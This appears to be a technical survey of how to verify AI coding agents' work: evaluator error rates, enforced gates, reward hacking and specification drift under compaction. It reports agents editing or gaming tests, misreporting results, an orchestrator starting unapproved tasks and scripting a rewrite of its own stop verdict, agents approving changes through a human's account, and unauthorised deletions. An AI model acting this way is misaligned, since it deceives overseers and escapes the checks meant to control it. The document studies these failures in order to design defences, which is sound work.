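*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better results from a system that gives more specific feedback. The agent submits claims while it works, and the verifier returns a counterexample for each one it refutes. On mathematics problems and terminal tasks, if the agent tries to stop without approval, the verifier sends it back to work, up to three times. With the verifier, the agent solved 16 terminal tasks that it had failed alone, but failed six that it had solved alone. It gained 11 security tasks and lost three, and gained three mathematics problems and lost none.

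### What a pass is worth

How much confidence a pass deserves depends on the evaluator's errors and on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let p be the probability that a claim of completion is true, a the rate of false fails and b the rate of false passes. Suppose p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Of 100 claims, 60 are true, and the gate passes 54 of them. It also passes 8 of the 40 false ones. So 54 of the 62 passes are correct, or 87%. In general:

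P(done given pass) = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b)

Since each attempt has a 62% chance of passing, the agent needs 1 / 0.62, or about 1.6, attempts per gate on average. After ten independent gates, the chance that every milestone is truly done is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 25%. Without gates it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6%.

With a cap of three attempts per gate, about 5% of gates end in a handover to a person, and 43% of ten-gate runs need at least one handover. The 25% still applies to runs that pass all ten gates without a handover.

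False passes matter far more than false fails in a long run. If the shop halves the rate of false passes to 0.1, the chance that all ten milestones are done rises from 25% to 49%. Halving the rate of false fails raises that chance only to 27%, though it also avoids some unnecessary repairs.

The formula also puts the measured evaluators on a common scale. The table counts a result as a pass if Zhang and colleagues' evaluator did not reject it. For the other evaluators, p is calculated from the error rates that Sun and colleagues reported in their tests.

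| Evaluator | Truly done before the check (p) | False fails (a) | False passes (b) | Truly done among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, recent messages | 40% | 17% | 39% | 58% |
| Sun and colleagues, screenshots, desktop tasks | 44% | 25% | 28% | 68% |
| Sun and colleagues, screenshots, scientific software | 24% | 40% | 25% | 43% |
| Sun and colleagues, VeriCUA, scientific software | 24% | 40% | 5% | 77% |
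| Yang and colleagues, StateAct's final verdicts | 28% | 3% | 89% | 29% |

The screenshot judge had a slightly lower false-pass rate on scientific software than on ordinary desktop tasks, but its passes were much less reliable on scientific software because fewer runs had succeeded. StateAct's final pass gave almost no information about whether a task was fully correct. Its benefit came from the repairs it prompted, which the formula does not measure.

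#### When a pass would be certain

If b were zero, every pass would be correct. *Goal-Autopilot* (Youwang Deng, 2026) proves a similar result for a whole run. A run that ends in "done" has reached its goal if no check passes when its condition is false, the harness accepts "done" only after every check has run and passed, and the checks together cover the whole goal. Under these conditions, an incomplete or overly strict check can only cause the run to stop without claiming success.

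The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a model writes the checks. In early tests, a weak model changed the file name "hello.py" to "hellopy.py" in its plan, and the agent then built the wrong file and passed it. The same model replaced a list of forbidden file path types with one general error check. Deng added an automatic check that compares the plan with the request to catch such omissions.

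In the main experiment, with 70 coding tasks, three models and five repetitions, Goal-Autopilot falsely claimed success in 0.95% of runs. Two other harnesses did so in 8.1% and 25.1%. These figures are shares of all runs, so they favor a system that seldom claims success. In a small pilot, Goal-Autopilot finished four tasks correctly but didn't claim success on two of them because time ran out before its last check.

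#### Where the assumptions fail

The ten-gate calculation treats the milestones as independent, which they are not. If the first gate passes a faulty customer filter, everything built on it is more likely to be wrong, which lowers p at later gates. A shared misreading of the request can also make several verdicts wrong at once. When errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where each run is either right at every gate or wrong at every gate, the chance of a fully correct result would be 87% instead of 25%.

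Requiring approval from two evaluators with the error rates above would raise the ten-gate figure to 72% if their mistakes were unrelated. The second evaluator adds little if both misread the request in the same way, so a model is better paired with a script that has a fixed expected answer than with another copy of the same model.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same after each repair. It could rise because the agent now knows what failed, or fall because the remaining work is the part the agent finds difficult. In StateAct's test, 21% of the tasks that the gate sent back ended in full success, compared with 30% of the others. If p falls to 0.2 after a failed attempt and the error rates stay the same, work that passes on the next attempt has only a 53% chance of being correct.

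Repeating a check increases the chance of a false pass. An evaluator that passes unfinished work at random 20% of the time has a 49% chance of passing it at least once in three attempts. The harness should therefore require a relevant change before it repeats a check, and keep the earlier reasons for rejection. Scripts are less prone to this problem because they usually give the same result on the same state.

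Finally, a and b are seldom known. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that a verifier's score comes with no guaranteed error rate, and offers a statistical method for limiting how often the verifier flags a successful run as a failure. To estimate a and b roughly, the shop can extend its trial with the missing customer filter by running the gate on several correct versions of the export and several deliberately faulty ones. This will show how often the gate misses those faults, but the agent may make others.

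## Whether agents respect the gate and the criteria

An evaluator's error rates matter only if its verdict takes effect. An agent that runs its own checks can skip one, carry on after a failure or edit the criterion. Even an agent that does none of these can build something that satisfies the wording of a criterion but is useless to the person who wrote it.

### Three ways to enforce a gate

In *Introducing Consort*, Kevin Hartman (2026) sorts spec-driven tools by how much of the process an agent can ignore. Hartman works at the data company Databricks, and Consort is his own framework.

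| Mode | What keeps the agent to the process | Hartman's example | In the CSV example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Instructions that the agent may ignore | Superpowers, a set of written instructions for coding agents | The prompt tells the agent to run the export script before it continues |
| Front-loaded structure | A strong specification and plan, then trust during the build | Spec Kit | The shop approves every criterion, and the agent builds to the end on its own |
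| Controls the agent cannot edit | Programs and permissions outside the agent's reach | Consort | The harness runs the script and starts the next milestone only after a pass |

In Consort, an ordinary program decides which step comes next, so no model can skip a check. The program locks the approved tests during each unit of work and records a pass only when those tests succeed on a temporary copy of a real database. A person must also approve each gate. Hartman expects these controls to produce fewer hidden faults and more maintainable code, but he leaves testing this to a future experiment. He also acknowledges that they are too cumbersome for a throwaway prototype.

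Written instructions have some effect on agents' behavior. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot with 76 pairs of harmless tasks, in which Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request when the prompt stated what was in and out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement. Long lists of rules work less well. On another benchmark the paper cites, the best system obeyed 70.1% of individual constraints but met every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from the plans they were given. Unless something outside the agent enforces a gate, it is another instruction the agent may not follow.

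### A workflow held together by instructions

Abdo and Brom, at the Federal Institute of Brasília, studied a workflow with many gates, almost all of which were instructions to the model. They had used it with Claude Code, mostly running Claude Opus 5, on nine features in seven of their own projects in September and October 2026. Four features were software. The other five produced books, material for a research article, and the paper on this study.

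In this workflow, a person approves a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, in turn. Before each approval, a reviewing agent checks the document for a fixed list of defects. During the build, a main agent, the orchestrator, gives each task to a fresh agent along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. If it finds a change that no task declared, it is supposed to stop. Nothing forces it to, because the orchestrator itself runs the check, records the result and decides whether to continue.

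The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks, but 291 of the 293 unfinished tasks belonged to two book revisions, one of which was still in progress. Five of the nine features were complete.

The logs contain 247 block checks. The orchestrator flagged 11 of them for undeclared changes, and the check stopped the work in four cases.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | What happened next |
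|---|---|---|
| Cloud-synchronisation software | 6 | The check stopped the work three times. Twice the work stopped because a task had failed. Once the orchestrator deleted the files without asking, and the work then paused |
| The orchestrator, at the researchers' request or with their authorisation | 3 | The work continued each time, once despite a logged stop |
| A test command that rebuilt undeclared files | 1 | The work continued |
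| A task agent that ran an extra syntax check | 1 | The check stopped the work |

The ignored stop began when the orchestrator asked whether to keep the original figures in a book chapter or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved these tasks, but the orchestrator edited and started them within two minutes, without asking. When the researchers saw the new figures, they ordered the original ones restored.

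That reversal was itself an undeclared change, so the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to rewrite the verdict as "yes, continued", but the script edited the wrong row and left the original verdict in place. The orchestrator checked the next block four minutes later, with no message from the researchers in between. The researchers wanted the reversal, so stopping would not have prevented any damage. But if the script had worked, the log would have shown no sign of a stop.

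The number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. Abdo and Brom found others that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. At least three times, the orchestrator also took a new inventory that absorbed changes from outside the tasks. Abdo and Brom did not count these cases, because it was a matter of judgment whether a change they had authorised was undeclared. The agents that carried out single tasks kept to their files much better, and the logs contain only one undeclared change by them in the project folder. These agents broke other rules, for example by deleting temporary folders without confirmation.

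#### What the reviewer found and what it cost

The 111 surviving reports from the reviewing agent cover 20 documents in four projects. For 15 of these documents, including every specification and every task list, the reviewer reported at least one defect serious enough to block approval on the first review. Eleven of the blocking findings concerned a subjective acceptance criterion, and nine concerned a check that nobody could run as written. Both faults are common in acceptance criteria, and the reviewer raised them before any code depended on them. Abdo and Brom did not verify the findings, and only five of the 111 reports found nothing wrong, so some findings may have been false alarms.

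The instructions asked for one review per document. In the three projects with usable transcripts, the orchestrator requested 51 extra reviews, which used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens in those projects. Thirty of the extra reviews followed a report with no blocking defect, and six of those thirty found a blocking defect in the revised document. A strict limit of one review would have missed these defects. Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user the cost of each extra review and letting the user decide.

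The orchestrator also compromised the reviewer's independence. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, it added its own text, such as a claim that it had already fixed earlier defects.

#### Limits of the study

Every project used the gates, so Abdo and Brom cannot show that the gates prevented anything. They designed the workflow, were its only users and studied their own work. Claude Code did the analysis under their direction, using logs it had written, and no second person repeated the classification. Several projects had no transcripts. The attempted rewrite is among the firmer findings, since Abdo and Brom checked it against a transcript and the project's history, and it reflects badly on their own workflow.

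### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A more direct comparison comes from Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*. They had agents translate parts of MCFM, a particle physics program, from Fortran into C++. In two of their arrangements, one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles. The arrangements differed in how they limited the agents:

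- **In code.** CodeScribe, the researchers' own harness, counted the agent's steps, rejected forbidden commands and protected the files that only people may edit.
- **In the prompt.** A version built in Claude Code stated the same rules as instructions and gave the agents unrestricted access.

The writing agent often exceeded its limits when they were set in the prompt, and once took 67 steps against a limit of 30. It never exceeded them when they were set in code.

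The runs with enforced limits cost less per file but did not translate more files. Three CodeScribe runs with Claude Opus 5 translated 12 to 15 files each, at $0.95 to $1.07 per file. Two Claude Code runs with the same model translated 13 files at $1.88 each and 15 files at $1.18 each. The cheaper Claude Code run had reused notes from an earlier run. The harnesses also differed in their tools and in their control over stored prompts, so the limits may explain only part of the saving.

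Strict limits also use up an agent's steps, because every rejected command counts as one. Claude Sonnet 5 used much of its CodeScribe budget on retries and finished only three files in each of two runs, at about $2 per file. With the rules in the prompt, a single Sonnet 5 run also finished three files, at $1.12 each. If a harness blocks commands that the agent needs for ordinary work, the agent may have little budget left for the task.

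### Meeting the letter of a criterion

An agent can also pass a gate without doing the work the criterion was meant to check, which researchers call reward hacking. The shop's agent might write an export that is correct for the test account and wrong for every other customer. The script would report a pass, and the agent would not have skipped or changed the gate.

In ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell such a result from an honest mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the specification, as if the shop required all 100,000 orders and a test expected 99,999. The prompt included instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions.

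The researchers used 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter problems. Each had one version with a single wrong expected value in its tests and another with tests that contradicted each other. On the real projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 passed about half of the contradictory ones. On the shorter problems with a wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Some agents changed the tests, while others left them alone and fitted their code to the wrong answer.

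The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the shorter problems. In the contradictory version, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the real projects, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.

Gates may make the behaviour slightly more common, because they send failed work back. On average across all the models, when agents could resubmit after a failure, the share of ordinary tasks they solved rose from 80% to 83%, and their rate on contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

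Evidence is mixed on whether agents commit more violations on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more violations on tasks that were easy in their original form. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models on 20 tasks, found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. The two results may be compatible. Tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so an easier task only makes a workaround easier to find. When an honest solution exists but the agent can't find it, difficulty gives the agent a reason to look for a workaround.

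### Results on late-2026 models

The newest models differ from each other more than the models of 2025 did. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small coding tasks in the style of *ImpossibleBench*. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Each model worked on every task under six conditions, for a total of 120 runs per model.

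| Model | Runs that satisfied the wrong test | Of those, runs whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |

In 97% of the 467 violations, the agent recognised in its recorded reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 22%, its final report still described the code as if it followed the specification. Kimi K3 usually broke the specification openly and asked for a correction to the test, which a person at a gate could act on. Gemini's reports gave that person no information to act on.

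The instructions were partly to blame, because they asked for code that followed the specification and also said the task would be accepted once all tests passed, without saying which took priority. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling the agent to leave the wrong test failing and explain why, none of the seven models satisfied the wrong test in 280 further runs. In the matching original runs, the five models that had broken the specification did so 88% of the time.

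In *CheatBench* (2026), Phan, Yang and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety argue against using impossible tasks to measure cheating, because an obvious contradiction can lead an agent to treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it. Their own tasks appear solvable and include a hidden opportunity to cheat, such as another person's finished work. They also count failed attempts to cheat. The table shows six of the nine agents they tested.

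| Agent | Average over ten kinds of work | Software engineering | Knowledge work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 55% |

A model that behaves well on code may not do so when it writes a report for a client. The software result for GPT-6 Astra agrees with an audit by Scale AI, a company that runs AI evaluations. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, for evidence that the agent had knowingly used improper means to pass. Among OpenAI's models, the share of passed tasks with such evidence rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's,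 it rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Network access and other settings varied between runs, so the figures show a trend rather than a precise ranking of the models.

A low rate of shortcuts in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. When the prompt added that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the effect is general, a team that tries out its gate in an obvious test project will see better behaviour than it gets in ordinary work.

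Vague wording also inflates some of these rates. Hoang (2026) reports in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 games of an experiment described as measuring "your ability" at chess. When a linked file defined that phrase as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. General appeals are less effective. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work to their prompts reduced cheating but did not end it, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. General appeals may work less well than a definition because they leave the agent to decide what counts as a violation.

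### Remedies and their limits

#### Say what takes priority, and allow the agent to stop

The easiest remedy is to state in the task instructions that the specification outranks any check, and that the agent should leave a contradictory check failing and report it. The harness then needs an outcome for that report besides pass and fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory real-project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The remedy works only for conflicts that someone foresees or that the agent reports.

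Warning agents about a review is less dependable. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a person would examine every change to a file. The rate of breaking the specification fell from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3 and from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates for the other three models that had broken it hardly changed.

#### Let the agent read the criteria but not edit them

An agent that can edit a criterion can lower the standard. Anthropic's feature list relied on a strong warning against this. A harness can go further by storing the criteria where the agent can't write, or by restoring the original copies before every check. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) draws the same distinction for code between improving the work, for which a prompt may be enough, and preventing a change, which may require tools that block it. People still need a way to approve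 changes to the criteria, because some criteria will be wrong.

In *ImpossibleBench*, read-only tests helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which broke the rules mainly by changing tests. Read-only tests do little against an agent that fits its code to the test. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 27 of the 467 violations involved an edit to the test file. The other 440 would have passed a gate even if the agent had been unable to edit the criteria.

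#### Keep some scenarios from the builder

An agent cannot fit its code to a test it has never seen. StrongDM, a company that set out to build software without handwritten code, found that its agent soon took shortcuts that satisfied narrow tests. It now writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and stores many of them outside the code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, compares this to aggressive testing by an outside quality team.

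For the CSV download, the shop can publish the criterion and hold back the test data. The agent then knows that the file must contain all of a customer's orders and nobody else's, but not which accounts the script will create, how many orders they will have or which product names contain commas. *SpecBench* (2026) uses a similar split to measure reward hacking on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. It compares the shares of visible and held-back tests that an agent's code passes. The shop could make the same comparison, although a large gap can also come from honest work that covers too few cases.

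Hiding tests has three drawbacks:

- **Lower performance.** In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents solved.
- **Leaks through feedback.** A detailed failure report helps the agent with repairs, but it also reveals the hidden scenario. The shop can name the broken criterion and generate new accounts for the next attempt.
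- **Other routes to the answer.** Luo and colleagues repaired benchmark tasks in which agents could find protected information. Blocking the route an agent had used was not always enough, because the same information was still available elsewhere. They now follow each repair with fresh attempts, and after their final repairs no agent reached the information.

Careful task design seems to reduce cheating. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgment, limited the opportunities for shortcuts in its tasks and worded its prompts to discourage them. Its auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Two of those models cheated in nearly half of the situations in *CheatBench*. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and definitions of cheating, so design may explain only part of the contrast.

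#### Run the check outside the agent's session

If the harness runs the check, records the verdict and starts the next milestone, the agent has no verdict to rewrite. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can already refuse completion or require tests through hooks like Claude Code's Stop hook. Codex also has hooks, and both Codex and Claude Code offer sandboxes that restrict what the agent can reach. Teams still have to decide which check each hook should run.

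False alarms disrupt work more when nobody can ignore a stop. Synchronisation software caused six of the 11 flagged checks in Abdo and Brom's projects, and an enforced rule would have halted the work each time. They propose comparing files by their contents instead of their dates and sizes, and declaring in advance which other programs may write to the folder. They also propose a formal way for people to request changes during a round. They have not tested any of these proposals.

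A model that reads the transcript is a weaker safeguard. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the real projects. Some agents justified their code as keeping compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

Enforced gates also depend on who can give approval. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The software enforced the rule, but the agent could use an account that satisfied it. Approvals should therefore come from an account that agents cannot use.

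## Re-reading and amending the original specification

Even a gate that nobody can bypass gives the wrong result if its criteria no longer match the request. Suppose that after several rewrites, the shop's plan has only one condition left for large accounts, which is that the export must finish within 60 seconds. The complete file takes three minutes, so the agent cuts it off after 10,000 rows, and it passes the gate. The agent has followed the plan and hasn't changed any criteria. But the shop asked for the "full order history", and anyone who rereads that request will see that 90,000 orders are missing.

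### How the request gets lost

An agent can stop following the original specification while the text is still in its context window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes a coding agent called OPENDEV, reports that early instructions influence the model less as a session grows. An agent that was supposed to finish every task may then declare success with half of them undone. The same seems to happen with prohibitions. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study by Gamage in which they weakened as conversations grew longer, an effect Gamage attributes to diluted attention rather than compaction.

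Compaction can remove the specification's original wording. The summary that replaces it is written in a different voice, and *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) warns that this can change which questions seem settled and how cautious the agent is. An agent that doesn't know what the summary left out also has little reason to look for it.

The request can also change as it is rewritten into the plan, then the task list, then the criteria. Each rewrite can drop, alter or add a condition. If each rewrite is based only on the previous document and keeps a given condition 90% of the time, the condition reaches the criteria 73% of the time. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on building benchmarks, found that disagreements between separately written task documents are a recurring cause of faulty checks. To prevent this, it proposes generating the instructions, test environment, reference solution and checks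 from a single specification.

### Experiments on drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by making an agent the manager of a simulated stock portfolio. They gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then tried to make it drift from that goal. In some runs, emails and news articles favoured a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering the agent to switch. In others, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to its original goal.

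The main drift score compares an undisturbed run with one under pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that serve its goal in the first run and 60% in the second, the drift is 0.2. When the researchers simply stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Drift fell significantly in every case when they added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other.

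Emphasizing the original goal did not keep most agents from drifting after they had pursued a temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to its original goal after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones, so an evaluator has to check for omissions as well as wrong actions. Asking the agent what its goal is may also help, because the agents that drifted most were also the ones that most often stated a goal resembling the competing one.

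To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions explained little. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own responses with random text, drift grew with the number of such responses. This is only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant and an agent that copied the random text could not trade at all, which counted as maximum drift. The four models date from 2024, and the researchers advise against using this test on newer ones.

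If agents do imitate their own earlier output, a reminder has to outweigh hours of work in the same context. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, provide some evidence of how much performance a reminder can recover. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% to 65%. The models guessed at missing details, proposed solutions too early and then relied on them too much.

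For two models and four of the tasks, the researchers also tried repeating the earlier pieces:

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, with all of them restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| One piece per turn, with the earlier ones repeated every time | 65.3% | 61.8% |

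The final restatement recovered 52% of the loss for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o mini. Repeating the pieces at every turn recovered 18% and 31%. The second and fourth rows are the most telling comparison for gates. In both, the last message the model received contained all the pieces, but in the fourth row it came after a conversation full of the model's own attempts, and the scores were 14 and 18 points lower. This is a good reason to have a separate evaluator re-read the specification in a fresh context instead of reminding the agent in its old one. Laban and Hayashi similarly advise users to gather the requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

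These results come from old models in short conversations, and an agent with a written specification does not have to wait for its instructions. The loss also depends on the task. When the researchers revealed a document for translation two sentences at a time, the two models did about as well as with the whole document, because each part could be translated on its own. Similarly, the coding agents in Feng and colleagues' benchmark may have done better when requirements arrived in stages because each stage was a piece of work with its own checks.

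### What compaction removes

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether individual rules survived repeated summaries. Their agents had to rebuild command-line programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

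The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which developers had stated 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, losing only 6% of the feature requirements but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can recover a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but those files usually contain no trace of a prohibition. In the CSV example, the download requirement would probably survive compaction, but the ban on new dependencies is at greater risk.

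Some remedies did not improve task scores. Compacting earlier or later had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, the two models with very large context windows that compacted often enough to test. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not help any model, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark from 0.38 to about 0.24. These scores measure whether the product works, not whether the agent obeyed its rules, so a saved copy might still help the agent follow them. Rules lost in compaction cannot explain why some agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

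*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more clearly links a lost rule to a harmful action. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in their next message, the agent deleted emails without approval in only 13 sessions.

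In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never crossed the limits on their actions when the compacted context still contained those limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. This result is cleaner than the email test's, perhaps because the reminder in the email test came after a summary that, in at least one session, already described the job as deleting emails.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of constraints, compared with 81% in the real sessions. In those tests, they planted each constraint in a long conversation about other things and mostly used smaller models to write the summaries. The 81% also includes requirements for features, which summaries keep most easily. The rate for a given agent could be anywhere between the two.

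Emphatic wording and repetition both helped, but the benefit of repetition levelled off at about 30 mentions. A separate list worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into the list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that respected the constraint rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. If a task has a written specification, the harness can attach that instead, without needing a model to make a list.

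### How to re-read the specification

The comparison with the original is a separate part of the gate, and it has four steps:

1. **Load the original text unchanged**, along with any approved amendments. The evaluator should read it before it sees the plan, the criteria or the agent's report.
2. **List the requirements** in the original's own words. Prohibitions belong on the list, and so do small words such as "full" and "never".
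3. **Attach evidence to each one** from the current state of the work. A line in the plan or a ticked task is not evidence.
4. **Mark the differences.** A requirement is *missing* if the work does not address it or nobody has evidence that it does. It is *altered* if the work does something else in its place. Anything in the work or the criteria that the original does not call for is *added*.

For the shortened export, the result would be:

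| Original | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Let customers download" | A test customer clicks the button and receives a file | Met |
| "Their full order history" | The database has 100,000 orders for this account and the file has 10,000 | Altered |
| "As a CSV file" | A CSV parser reads every row | Met |
| Works for accounts with 100,000 orders | The same file, which stops at 10,000 | Altered |
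| No new dependency | Nobody has compared the library lists | Missing |
| Never shows another customer's orders | Every order in the file belongs to the test customer, and a request for someone else's file returns an error | Met |
| Nothing | The plan sets a 60-second limit | Added |

The gate should fail here even though the plan's only criterion for large accounts passed. The agent has to restore the missing orders, and someone has to write a criterion for them, or the next rewrite could lose them again. A person at the shop decides whether to approve, relax or remove the 60-second limit. Added requirements are often harmless, but this one gave the agent an incentive to cut the file short.

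The best times for this comparison are at every gate and before the agent finishes. After each compaction, the harness should also reload the specification for the working agent. Rereading it usually adds few tokens, since a typical specification is short compared with the millions of tokens a long run can use.

Between gates, shorter reminders may be enough. The paper on OPENDEV argues that repeating all the instructions every few turns wastes tokens, so its harness sends a short message just before the agent is likely to go wrong, for example when it tries to finish with an item still open. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) assigns this job to a second agent, which checks the run at fixed intervals and decides whether to send a reminder.

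Whether to repeat information to the agent depends on how long that information applies. *OPRD* (2026), a training method for coding agents, distinguishes conditions that hold for the whole task, such as which files the agent may change, from feedback on a single decision, such as a test error. The shop's harness could repeat the ban on new dependencies whenever the agent is about to install something, but repeating an old error message would only distract the agent.

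### Why the original outranks the criteria

The shop approved the original request. The plan and the criteria are interpretations of it, often written by a model. If an interpretation took precedence over the request, an evaluator could not discover that the interpretation was wrong, because it would compare the 10,000-row file with the 60-second limit and find no fault.

If the evaluator wrongly follows the original specification, it delays good work until a person settles the question, but if it wrongly follows an acceptance criterion, customers may receive incomplete files without anyone knowing. A criterion may still add detail where the original leaves something open, such as the order of the columns.

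The strongest argument for the criteria is that they can reflect what the team has learned since writing the request. TRW's contract required a one-second response time, and the prototype showed that four seconds would satisfy users. But that is a reason to change the contract, with the customer's agreement. If the team had quietly tested for four seconds without changing the contract, the customer would have had no say.

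Several systems already give the original specification this status. In one Anthropic harness, a builder and an evaluator agree on a contract. Prabaker and Wilson explain that the harness regularly inserts the original specification into both agents' sessions. The planner sets the product's outer limits at the start and does not keep rewriting them. The two agents can therefore negotiate the details of each feature with the original still in view.

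StructAgent extends the principle to individual milestones. Wu and colleagues tell the model that checks a milestone to treat the task instruction, not the milestone's label, as the ground truth. The final auditor's prompt includes the same rule as "TASK TEXT IS TRUTH". Even if the shop's milestone were labelled "large export finishes in time", a verifier with these instructions should still check for all 100,000 orders.

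*SuffiCE* (2026) uses a compaction prompt that keeps the task description next to the summary and has the model restate the objective in its own words. Because both texts are in the context, a later reader can notice if the restatement has departed from the original.

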